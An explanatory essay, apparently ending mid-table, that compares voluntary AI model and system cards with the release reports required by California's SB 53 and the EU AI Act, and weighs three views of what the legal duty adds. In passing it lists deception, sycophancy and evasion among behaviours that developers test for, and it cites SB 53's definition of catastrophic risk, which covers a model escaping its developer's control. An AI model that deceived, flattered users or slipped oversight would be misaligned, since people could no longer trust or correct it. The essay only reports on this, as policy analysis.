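# Legally required release reports for frontier AI models compared with voluntary system cards

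## The voluntary documents and the two laws

Companies that build advanced AI models usually publish a document about each model when they release it. A model card is the shorter kind and covers the model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is longer and also covers safety tests, the safeguards around the model and the developer's reasons for releasing it. Leading developers published both kinds before any law on frontier AI required it.

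California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most capable models to publish a transparency report with each one. The European Union's AI Act requires them to write technical documentation, most of which goes to a regulator or to business customers and need not be published. Whether either law changed what outsiders can learn about a new model depends on what developers were already publishing voluntarily, so the comparison starts with those documents.

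### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They recommended that anyone releasing a machine-learning model attach a record of one or two pages. They were concerned about biased performance. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The documentation for such models, if any existed, gave buyers little basis for judging them.

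The model card template that Mitchell and colleagues proposed had nine sections. The first gave the model's developer, date, version, type and licence, and a contact for questions. The second covered intended uses and users. It also listed out-of-scope uses, an idea they took from warning labels on food and toys. Most of the other sections covered measurement, including results for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups, such as age and race together. The paper included example cards for a model that detects smiles in photographs and another that detects toxic comments.

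The template allowed companies to keep some information secret. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that disclosing training data might not be possible in practice, and suggested a bare minimum for those cases. They also wrote that the section of basic facts should not force a company to reveal proprietary training techniques. The reason they gave for a company to fill in a card was that customers could compare cards and make a better-informed choice between models. This market incentive works only as far as customers ask for the information.

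The term "system card" came a few years later and at first had a rather different meaning. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022), in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, proposed a document giving an overview of a machine-learning system's components, how they interact, and how the system uses different pieces of data. The proposal came from Meta and covered the systems behind personalisation, recommendation and ranking in its products. Meta's announcement, *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), presented the cards as a way to help everyday users understand how AI shapes what they see. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the concept and restates the argument that a card about the model alone can miss risk, because risk arises where data, model and product meet.

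OpenAI's documents show how the name "system card" came to be used for safety reporting on large language models. *Tracing the Evolution of Information Transparency for OpenAI's GPT Models* (Xu and Mustafaraj, 2024) collects nine documents on four generations of the company's models, as well as several versions of its usage policies. OpenAI published a model card for GPT-2 in November 2019 and one for GPT-3 in September 2020. In March 2023, it published a system card describing GPT-4's potential harms and what the company had done to reduce them.

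Xu and Mustafaraj coded each document for nine kinds of information and for the depth of disclosure within each. OpenAI became clearer about its models' limitations and how customers might use them, but more opaque about how it developed them, including the sources of training data, the training process and the resources consumed. Even its discussion of safety measures lacked detail. The study covers only OpenAI and stops at GPT-4, so it can't show what other companies did, but it gives a reason not to assume that a longer card is more open in every respect.

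Anthropic's *Model reporting and information sharing*, written when the company's most recent card was for Claude 2, committed it to releasing a model card with every future model. The cards have since grown much longer. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), a blog post on software testing, puts the assessment in the June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 at six pages. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview runs to more than 200 pages. It covers deployment risks, honesty and evasion, and it includes an analysis by a psychologist. Developers use "model card" and "system card" for much the same kind of document, so the label does not reliably indicate what a document contains.

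So what did a leading developer's card hold by late 2025, just before California's law took effect? *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) contains a structured review of the documentation for several flagship models of that year, and it found major differences in scope, depth and structure:

- For GPT-5, OpenAI provided the most extensive safety evaluations. They included red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by several outside organisations, assessments of biological risk, cybersecurity stress tests, and tests for deception and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.
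- For Gemini 3, Google had detailed sections on training data, architecture, sustainability and safety evaluations, with a further part on frontier safety.
- For Grok 4.1, xAI concentrated on when the model refuses requests, how well it withstands attack, and knowledge that has both harmless and harmful uses, with some material on data and training.
- For Llama 4, Meta emphasised the environmental footprint, safeguards, critical risks and the model's behaviour under fine-tuning, meaning further training for a particular purpose.

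All four had something on safety or dangerous uses. Beyond that, readers could expect a section on a particular subject, such as the energy used in training, from some developers but could not count on one from others. The same paper also counted which categories of information appeared across 100 model cards. Technical categories appeared in more than 90 percent of the cards, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. The count does not measure how well a card covers a topic, but it suggests that the long safety sections of the best-known cards were not typical of model documentation.

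California's legislators described the situation in similar terms in the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). They acknowledged that the major developers had already made it an industry best practice to publish frontier AI frameworks, standing documents in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. But they also found that not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient reporting, and concluded that reporting should be mandatory and standardised.

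### What California requires at release

The governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A company's revenue and the size of its model determine whether it must publish a transparency report and how much the report must include.

The first test is the amount of computing power used in training. The statute defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It becomes a frontier model when its training uses more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (a floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step by a computer). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement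 learning. Neither stage exceeds the threshold alone, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is a frontier model.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to train one. The statute counts the computing power the developer intends to use as well as what it has already used, so a developer can qualify before the training run ends. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a small laboratory inside a large corporate group is a large frontier developer from the start, while an independent start-up that trains a frontier model on its investors' money may not be.

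A developer must publish the report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying a model means letting someone outside the company use, change or copy it, or build it into other software. This includes selling access over the internet and offering a free download of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. It doesn't include giving the model to an outside party primarily for development or evaluation. A company also doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally.

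Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must include seven items:

1. the address of its website;
2. a means by which a person can communicate with it;
3. the model's release date;
4. the languages the model supports;
5. the forms of output it supports, such as text or images;
6. its intended uses;
7. any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on its use.

A large frontier developer must add summaries of four further things:

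1. its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, conducted under its frontier AI framework;
2. the results of those assessments;
3. the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
4. the other steps it took to fulfil the framework with respect to this model.

A developer could fit the first seven items on half a page. None of them requires a test result, and neither list requires information about training data, computing power or energy use. All the safety content is in the four summaries, and SB 53 doesn't set their length, method or level of detail. How much a summary has to cover depends largely on the developer's own framework, since the assessments in question are those the framework provides for.

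SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a frontier AI framework, publish it, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters. One is the thresholds at which it judges that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 lets the developer choose. Others include the safeguards it applies at those thresholds, its use of outside assessors, and how it decides when a modified model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.

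SB 53 also defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Many of the subjects that late-2025 cards covered, such as sycophancy, fall outside that definition, at least in their ordinary forms, so a developer could drop them from its next card without omitting anything that SB 53 requires.

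Under SB 53, a developer can comply by publishing the required information as part of a larger document, "including a system card or model card". A company that already publishes system cards therefore does not need a separate report, as long as the card contains the listed items and appears on time. The law also encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

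California requires developers to publish a report when they release a frontier model to outsiders, but it keeps their filings about internal use confidential. Large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report to the office. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

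The thresholds may change. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), directs the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards. The department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would have to enact.

New York and Illinois have passed related laws on frontier AI. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

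### Four European documents and their readers

The EU rules cover many more models. The AI Act places duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning any company, in Europe or elsewhere, that develops such a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, a category whose providers have additional duties. A provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the category.

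These thresholds differ from California's. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules but is not a frontier model under SB 53, whose threshold is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. The EU also doesn't use revenue to set duties the way California does, although smaller companies may give less detail in some reports. In the statement that opens the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's guidance on systemic risk assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would carry the additional duties. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold within a few years unless the Commission adjusted it.

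Four documents matter for a comparison with system cards, and the main difference between them is who gets to read each one.

The first is the technical file for the regulator. Under the EU AI Act's *Annex XI*, every provider must record the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, release date, architecture, number of parameters, and forms of input and output. The file must also describe the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the data and its sources, the computing power and training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must add detailed descriptions of its evaluation strategies and results, any adversarial testing it did, and the system architecture. Much of this resembles a thorough system card, but the file is written for the AI Office, the body within the European Commission that enforces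 these rules, which sees it only on request. National authorities that need information from the file for their own supervision must go through the AI Office.

The second document is for downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. For example, a firm whose tool for summarising medical records runs on a general-purpose model has to know what the model can and cannot do, both to make the product work and to meet its own obligations under the EU AI Act. The Act's *Annex XII* lists what downstream providers must receive. Much of the list repeats Annex XI, including the architecture and number of parameters. Some of it is practical information for engineers, such as the maximum size of inputs and how the model interacts with outside hardware and software. The list omits design rationale, computing power and energy, and its entry on training data is shorter.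 The European Commission expects model providers to make this information available to downstream providers without being prompted by the AI Office. But Annex XII does not make the information public, and a journalist or researcher with no plans to build on the model has no claim to it under the annex.

The third document is the only one of the four that the Act requires every provider to publish. It is a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train the model, which providers write on a template from the AI Office. Providers of open-source models must publish it too. They are exempt from the duties to regulators and downstream companies if their licence permits use, modification and distribution without monetisation, they publish the model's weights and architecture, and the model does not pose systemic risk.

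The fourth document, the Model Report, applies only to models with systemic risk. It details a model's risks and the provider's case for releasing it. Under the European Commission's chapter on safety and security, the provider gives the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may submit an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days late. Of the four documents, this is the closest in purpose to the safety sections of a modern system card. However, the provider undertakes to publish only a summarised version, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It need not publish a summary for a model that meets the chapter's criteria for being similarly safe to, or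 safer than, an earlier one.

The table sets these documents beside the Californian ones and the voluntary card.

| Document | Trigger | Reader | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary model card or system card | Release of a model, if the developer chooses | Anyone | Yes |
| Transparency report (SB 53) | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Anyone | Yes, with limited redactions |
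| Frontier AI framework (SB 53) | Status as a large frontier developer; review at least once a year | Anyone | Yes, with limited redactions |
| Summary of risk from internal use (SB 53) | Every three months, or on another schedule the developer sets | California's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| Annex XI documentation (EU) | Placing a general-purpose model on the market; delivery on request | AI Office | No duty to publish |
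| Annex XII information (EU) | Placing a general-purpose model on the market | Downstream providers | No duty to publish |
| Summary of training content (EU) | Placing a general-purpose model on the market | Anyone | Yes |
| Model Report (EU Code of Practice) | Placing a model with systemic risk on the market | AI Office | A summary, only where necessary for systemic risk |

### A voluntary code for compulsory duties

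The AI Act itself requires three of the four documents: the regulator's file, the information for downstream providers and the training summary. For models with systemic risk, it also requires providers to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Model Report, with its contents and deadlines, comes from the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted to turn the Act's general duties into specific steps.

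The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it was published on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A provider that signs can show that it complies with the Act by adhering to the Code, and the Commission offers less paperwork and more legal certainty in return. A provider that doesn't sign must still meet all its duties under the Act, show by other adequate means that it does, and explain those means to the AI Office. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list these explanations and signatories' Model Reports among the documents that providers submit through a secure official platform.

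The Code is voluntary in a different sense from a system card. A company that published no card in 2023 broke no rule and had no duty to provide a substitute, whereas a company that doesn't sign the Code must still meet its legal obligations another way. Signing does not guarantee compliance either. The text in AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence that a provider has met its obligations.

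Most of the well-known Western developers have signed the Code of Practice. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta is not on the list. Some systemic-risk models may therefore have no Model Report, depending on who made them, but every provider of such a model must prepare an Annex XI file.

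The Code supplies a template, the Model Documentation Form, for the regulator's file and the downstream information. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a plain-language guide from a nonprofit that works on AI risk, summarises the form's headings: licensing, identification, technical specifications, intended uses, integration, training method, data sets, and energy and computing power. Signatories must keep each version for ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also publish contact details for information requests from the AI Office and downstream providers. When a downstream provider requests further information it needs, they must answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. In the AGORA text, signatories are asked only to consider whether they can disclose some or all of the documentation to the public, so a developer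 that completes the form can keep its commitment without publishing any of it.

### When each duty began

Since 2 August 2025, the EU duties have applied to every general-purpose model that a provider places on the market from that date on. For the first year, the AI Office had no power to enforce them. It received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and the Commission indicated that signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment would be presumed to be acting in good faith.

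Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, the AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The recent AI Omnibus, an amending law that postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems, did not change this date. The firm finds it hard to predict how the office will use its powers, and notes that the office still prefers to start with dialogue. The new powers matter a good deal for the Annex XI file, because the regulator sees it only on request. Between August 2025 and August 2026, a provider could be legally required to have the file, but no one could compel the provider to hand it over.

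Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the chairs of the Code's safety chapter named as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market when the Code appeared in July 2025. California has no comparable transition because its duty applies to each deployment. A model released in 2025 needs a transparency report only if a substantially modified version follows.

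The dates make it hard to compare disclosures from before and after the laws. The cards for Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 came out after the EU duties had begun but shortly before SB 53 took effect, so California did not yet require them. Their developers could still have known what was coming, because legislators had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and a first draft of the EU Code was circulating by November 2024. If a late-2025 card already contains everything on California's list, the developer may have included it out of habit or in anticipation of the law. The GPT-4 system card of March 2023 is better evidence of what a company did unprompted, but it is much older than the reports it would be compared with. Cards were growing during those years anyway, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of the law.

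## Three views of what the legal duty adds

People who agree on what SB 53 and the EU rules require still disagree about what the rules have changed, because the dates don't allow a clean before-and-after comparison. The published arguments fall roughly into three positions. The codification view is that the laws wrote down what leading developers already did. The obligation view is that a legal duty achieves things that goodwill does not, such as getting reports from every developer and forbidding them to stop. The sceptical view is that outsiders learn little from required disclosure, or that the requirement makes the documents worse.

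Some people have contributed to more than one of these views. Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, was a lead writer of the policy report behind much of the obligation view, and also co-wrote a paper that a good part of the sceptical case is based on. California's legislators expressed both the codification view and the obligation view in one sentence of SB 53.

### Existing practice, written into law

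The codification view starts from the text of the Californian statute, which accepts a system card in place of a separate report. In the version that AGORA reproduces, this clause applies to each paragraph of requirements separately. The seven basic items are in one paragraph and the four risk summaries in another, so a large developer could apparently comply by putting the basic items in a short model card and the summaries in a longer system card. The statute defines twelve terms, including "property", but not "system card" or "model card". The legislators seem to have assumed that everyone affected knew what these documents were, and they designed the new duty around them.

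The legislators' finding about industry best practice also supports the codification view, but it covers only the standing frameworks, not the documents released with each model. For those documents, the codification view has to rely on the compliance clause, which shows that legislators expected existing cards to serve as the required documents but doesn't show that the cards already contained everything on the list.

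Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Anthropic, which endorsed it, both described the bill as codifying companies' existing voluntary commitments or practices. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener said that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments on safety testing and safety protocols, and he presented SB 53 as a way to codify them. Anthropic wrote that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and gave its own system cards as an example. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because a company that already pays for long safety documents loses little when the law requires them and may gain if its rivals have to start paying too.

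The broadest evidence comes from *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It covers nine frameworks up to June 2026: six bills from five US states, the safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice, the commitments that AI companies signed at the May 2024 Seoul summit, and a model law that Anthropic proposed. Four measures appear in all nine: the developer writes a safety framework, publishes at least part of it, assesses its models' risks and takes steps to reduce them. Among the state bills, CSIS found that the most demanding had failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law".

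The drafting history suggests how this happened. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in the comparison, from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan, kept that provision. A duty to hire an outside evaluator was added to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed before the final text, which only requires a large developer to state, in one of the four summaries, how far third-party evaluators were involved. New York's legislators dropped a similar duty from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. If legislators respond to companies' objections by removing the provisions that would change the companies' conduct, the remaining provisions will tend to describe what companies already do. Illinois is an exception because its recently approved law, SB 315,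 requires outside evaluation.

CSIS itself calls the process "coevolution", which is more complicated than legislators copying what companies had already done. Companies developed their frameworks while governments were asking for them, through President Biden's October 2023 executive order and the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. Many of the same experts, advocacy groups and companies then contributed to both the American bills and the European Code. A company may therefore adopt a practice that no law yet requires partly because it expects one to.

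For Europe, CSIS cites Oxford researchers who compared company frameworks with the measures in the Code's safety chapter and found a great deal of agreement. The codification view is harder to extend to the Annex XI file, which developers write for a regulator rather than the public. To apply it there, supporters must also claim that the file's contents were already in published cards or at least in companies' internal records.

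Outside observers often describe the laws in the same terms. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 contributing experts, counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. According to the report, most risk management is still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions are beginning to make some practices legally required. A California Assembly committee's analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable.

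The strongest version of this argument starts with a company whose last card before January 2026 already contained all eleven items on California's list. The law cannot be the reason those items were there, and if the next card also contains them, habit explains their inclusion just as well as the law does. On this view, what readers learn from the card results from the company's own choices and any pressure it felt from customers, staff and competitors.

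This view assumes that the leading developers are the right baseline, although a law also covers other developers, and the weakest reporter may matter more than the best. It also assumes that the leaders would have kept publishing as much without the law. If some of them were about to publish less, a law that held them to their existing practice would have changed a good deal, even though their reports would look the same as before.

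### What a duty gets that goodwill does not

In their finding about best practice, the legislators also said that reporting across the industry was not "consistent and sufficient". Their remedy combines a mandate, meant to bring in developers that publish little, with standardisation, meant to let readers compare those that publish a lot. On this reading, good system cards from a few companies support the case for the law, because they show that developers can write such documents.

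SB 53 builds on the work of a group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill, but Wiener rewrote SB 53 within weeks to follow its recommendations, and the statute's findings echo several of its principles.

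They concluded that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency and that there was "systemic opacity in key areas". They relied on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. On average, the developers scored 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for information about measures to reduce them, and 15 percent for information about a model's effects once people were using it.

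An average of this kind shows that reporting was patchy across the industry, but it doesn't show that the best cards were poor. Bommasani and colleagues evidently didn't think they were, because they used them as evidence. They quoted OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini on how close the company's models were to helping novices create known biological threats, and Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the model's capacity to assist cyberattacks. They objected that the public had this information only where a company had decided to provide it.

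Bommasani and colleagues illustrated the danger with the histories of tobacco and oil. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they funded campaigns to make the science look unsettled. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming quite accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues added that they weren't attributing the same motives to AI companies. Their point was that outsiders can't tell whether a company's account is complete, even if it is, when the company both holds the evidence and decides what to release.

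They proposed an approach they called "trust but verify". Because developers understand their models best, the state should let them describe the risks and choose their safeguards, but make sure others can check their claims. They also expected public reporting to change how companies compete. If every company's safety measures are visible and verified, a company that does less than the others will attract scrutiny, so each has a reason to improve. This requires widespread reporting. If a company publishes nothing, others can't compare its safety measures in detail, so a voluntary system tends to work worst on the developers it most needs to reach.

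Supporters of the obligation view also have an answer to the complaint that reporting is expensive. Bommasani and colleagues argued that companies already produce much of the information for their own operations, and can publish anything their competitors already know at little commercial cost. Supporters of the codification view rely on a similar fact, that developers were already doing the work, but conclude that the law adds little. Under the obligation view, the small burden means there is no good reason not to require reporting.

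Bommasani and colleagues suggested disclosing information to the government when it is too sensitive to publish. A public card can't serve this purpose because competitors and attackers can read it too. The EU's Annex XI file and California's confidential summaries of risk from internal use are both documents that officials have a legal right to receive and the public does not. Officials could use the information to write better rules, decide where to focus limited enforcement effort, and judge the AI systems that governments buy.

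According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, Anthropic argued that making these safeguards mandatory would stop rivals from rolling back their safety commitments to gain an edge. Safety reports take staff time, can delay a launch and sometimes contain embarrassing results, so a company that is falling behind has a reason to cut them. A law prevents this only for the content it requires. SB 53 would stop a large developer from omitting its risk assessments altogether, but the developer could still cut a 200-page card to the required summaries, or rewrite its framework if it published and justified the change.

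Support for a mandate extends beyond people who want heavy regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, accepts voluntary commitments as a start but argues that real safety needs enforceable standards and independent oversight.

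The fullest recent statement of the view is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment in November. It describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in the wrong policy, but waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime, with companies disclosing how they manage risk and government bodies checking their claims. *Trust but Verify* calls the law a "critical first step" and says it should not be the last, since California still has to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it hears about serious incidents. On this account, the law should be judged by what policymakers learn from it over several years, and comparing two system cards would miss most of its value.

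*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues) comes from people close to the law it describes. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California report. Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and contributed to *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor now works at the California office that receives developers' filings, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Because of these ties, the paper is a good source on the law's purpose but a less independent one on whether the law is succeeding.

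The obligation view holds only if at least some developers were publishing less than the law requires, or were likely to do so later. It also depends on companies taking enforcement seriously and officials reading what they receive. Otherwise, every developer may publish the required documents and still tell the public little.

### Too little to learn from

Sceptics complain that the duties require too little to inform anybody, and that legal duties make writers cautious. These complaints are easy to confuse but have different causes, and fixing one problem could make the other worse.

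Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* gives the most systematic version of the complaint about thinness, rating SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI. Security, transparency and cooperation are rated "partial", the highest rating any principle receives. Safety, accountability, governance, human-centredness and reliability are rated "vague". Explainability and data stewardship are rated "absent", the latter because SB 53 has no provisions on the origin or quality of training data. On transparency, the analysis finds the volume of disclosure strong but notes that nothing in the law checks whether readers understand or absorb the material. It concludes that controlling catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, while SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions".

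That last phrase goes too far, because a large developer must summarise the results of its risk assessments for each new frontier model, not just its intentions. Several of the low ratings also reflect the criteria chosen. SB 53 loses marks on safety because it does not prohibit any deployment, and on accountability because it does not require independent audits. In both cases, the law is penalised for being a disclosure law. According to the analysis, SB 1047 would have scored higher on these points, but California's political process rejected it. The narrower criticism that matters for release reports is that the law requires a developer to publish a summary of its findings, but not enough information for anyone to judge them.

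Advocates of stronger rules make the same point about enforcement. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement would have to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. ARI also quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough". This directly contradicts the Carnegie account, in which government verification is half of the design. The two accounts differ partly because Ziosi and colleagues are largely describing capacities that California has yet to build.

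CSIS gives another reason to expect that laws that follow industry practice will require little. It calls the most widely accepted measures the "minimum common denominator" and cites a Future of Life Institute index in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. A person can therefore be a sceptic because they fully accept the codification view, since if the practice was inadequate, a law that copies it will be too.

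*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most general version of the argument. It covers rules on training data, mainly California's 2024 law AB 2013 and the EU AI Act, and identifies three gaps that can cause a disclosure rule to fail.

The specification gap is the difference between what a rule is meant to achieve and the information it requires. For example, a person who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her writing needs a way to search the data, and she can't find out from a general description of the data sets.

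The enforcement gap is the difference between what a rule requires and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with American food labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both federal agencies in charge of food labels later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AI documents are harder to check than vitamin content, and government agencies have far fewer experts in AI.

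The impact gap remains even when a disclosure is relevant and accurate. The disclosure changes a company's behavior only if someone understands it, has an alternative to choose, and puts enough pressure on the company through that choice. American home buyers receive about 50 disclosure forms with a federal loan, and Shen and colleagues say the forms overwhelm buyers and do not curb predatory lending.

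The argument also applies to SB 53, with some adjustment. Legislators wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced models, and they asked for summaries whose length and method the developer chooses. An outside reader can't repeat the tests behind a summary about biological weapons, and a business that dislikes what one developer reports may find that competing models carry much the same risk. But the impact gap is probably less damaging here than it is for food labels, because few people expect ordinary customers to read risk assessments. Bommasani and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both hope that journalists, academics and nonprofits will interpret the documents for others. It is unclear whether the required text gives those experts enough information to do so.

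A weak disclosure can also take the place of a stronger one. The California report gives an example from tobacco regulation. The first federal rule, in 1966, put a single line on cigarette packs saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The industry had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, and Bommasani and colleagues think the weak label held back changes in smoking that a stronger one would have achieved. Critics use the term "transparency washing" for disclosure that lets a company or a legislature appear to have dealt with a problem. Bommasani and colleagues reply that disclosure makes accountability much more likely when it is public, follows clear standards and comes with a plan for using the information. SB 53 makes disclosure public, but it is less certain that four summaries of unspecified length amount to a clear standard.

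The criticism that the law requires too little assumes that developers will publish only what it requires. If they keep publishing long system cards, the statute's short list of requirements does no harm, and the critics can argue only that the law isn't responsible for what is good in those documents.

### Liability and guarded writing

Sceptics also complain that a legal duty can make developers less candid. In a voluntary card, a developer can speculate about a worrying test result, admit that it doesn't understand a behaviour, or describe a safeguard that worked badly. Under a legal duty, the same passage may become evidence. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer may have to defend each sentence it adds on the subject. Lawyers therefore have reason to cut or soften whatever the statute doesn't require, and although the law encourages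 developers to disclose more, it doesn't reward them for doing so.

Shen and colleagues argue that a developer that fully discloses its training data under AB 2013 may give copyright owners or privacy regulators the basis for a much larger case, while the penalty for an incomplete disclosure is comparatively small, so it may be rational to disclose badly or not at all. They expect some companies to publish text that complies but says very little, such as a list of thousands of sources in no useful order, or a phrase like "publicly available online content". Caution can also lead companies to state too much. After American law required food labels to declare sesame, more products were reported as containing it, because a manufacturer was less likely to be penalized for declaring sesame than for missing it. A system card written with the same caution would mention every conceivable risk without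 showing which ones worried the developer.

A related objection is that the law requires too much. R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, warns in *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses and impose heavy compliance costs. Developers that share these concerns will also write less in their reports.

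The two complaints lead to different remedies. Critics who think SB 53 requires too little will want longer lists, audits and larger penalties. Those who fear guarded writing will expect larger penalties to make it worse, and may prefer to give developers legal protection for candour or a confidential channel to a regulator. The EU's arrangement, in which the AI Office can read far more than the public, will appeal more to this second group.

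The argument that a legal duty makes writing more guarded assumes that earlier cards were candid, and that they were candid partly because mistakes had few consequences. Both assumptions are uncertain. Before any statute applied, companies already had commercial reasons to present their models favorably, and ordinary law on deceptive business practices covered their public statements. A duty not to mislead could also improve a document by removing reassuring claims that the developer can't support.

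### Questions of fact between them

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much the public is entitled to know. But the views also lead to different predictions about the documents, which the table summarizes. The entries are simplified, and few of the writers above would accept every entry in a column.

| Question | Codification view | Obligation view | Sceptical view |
|---|---|---|---|
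| Did earlier system cards contain the items on California's list? | Yes, at the leading developers | At some developers, in no consistent form | Perhaps, but a card can contain them and inform nobody |
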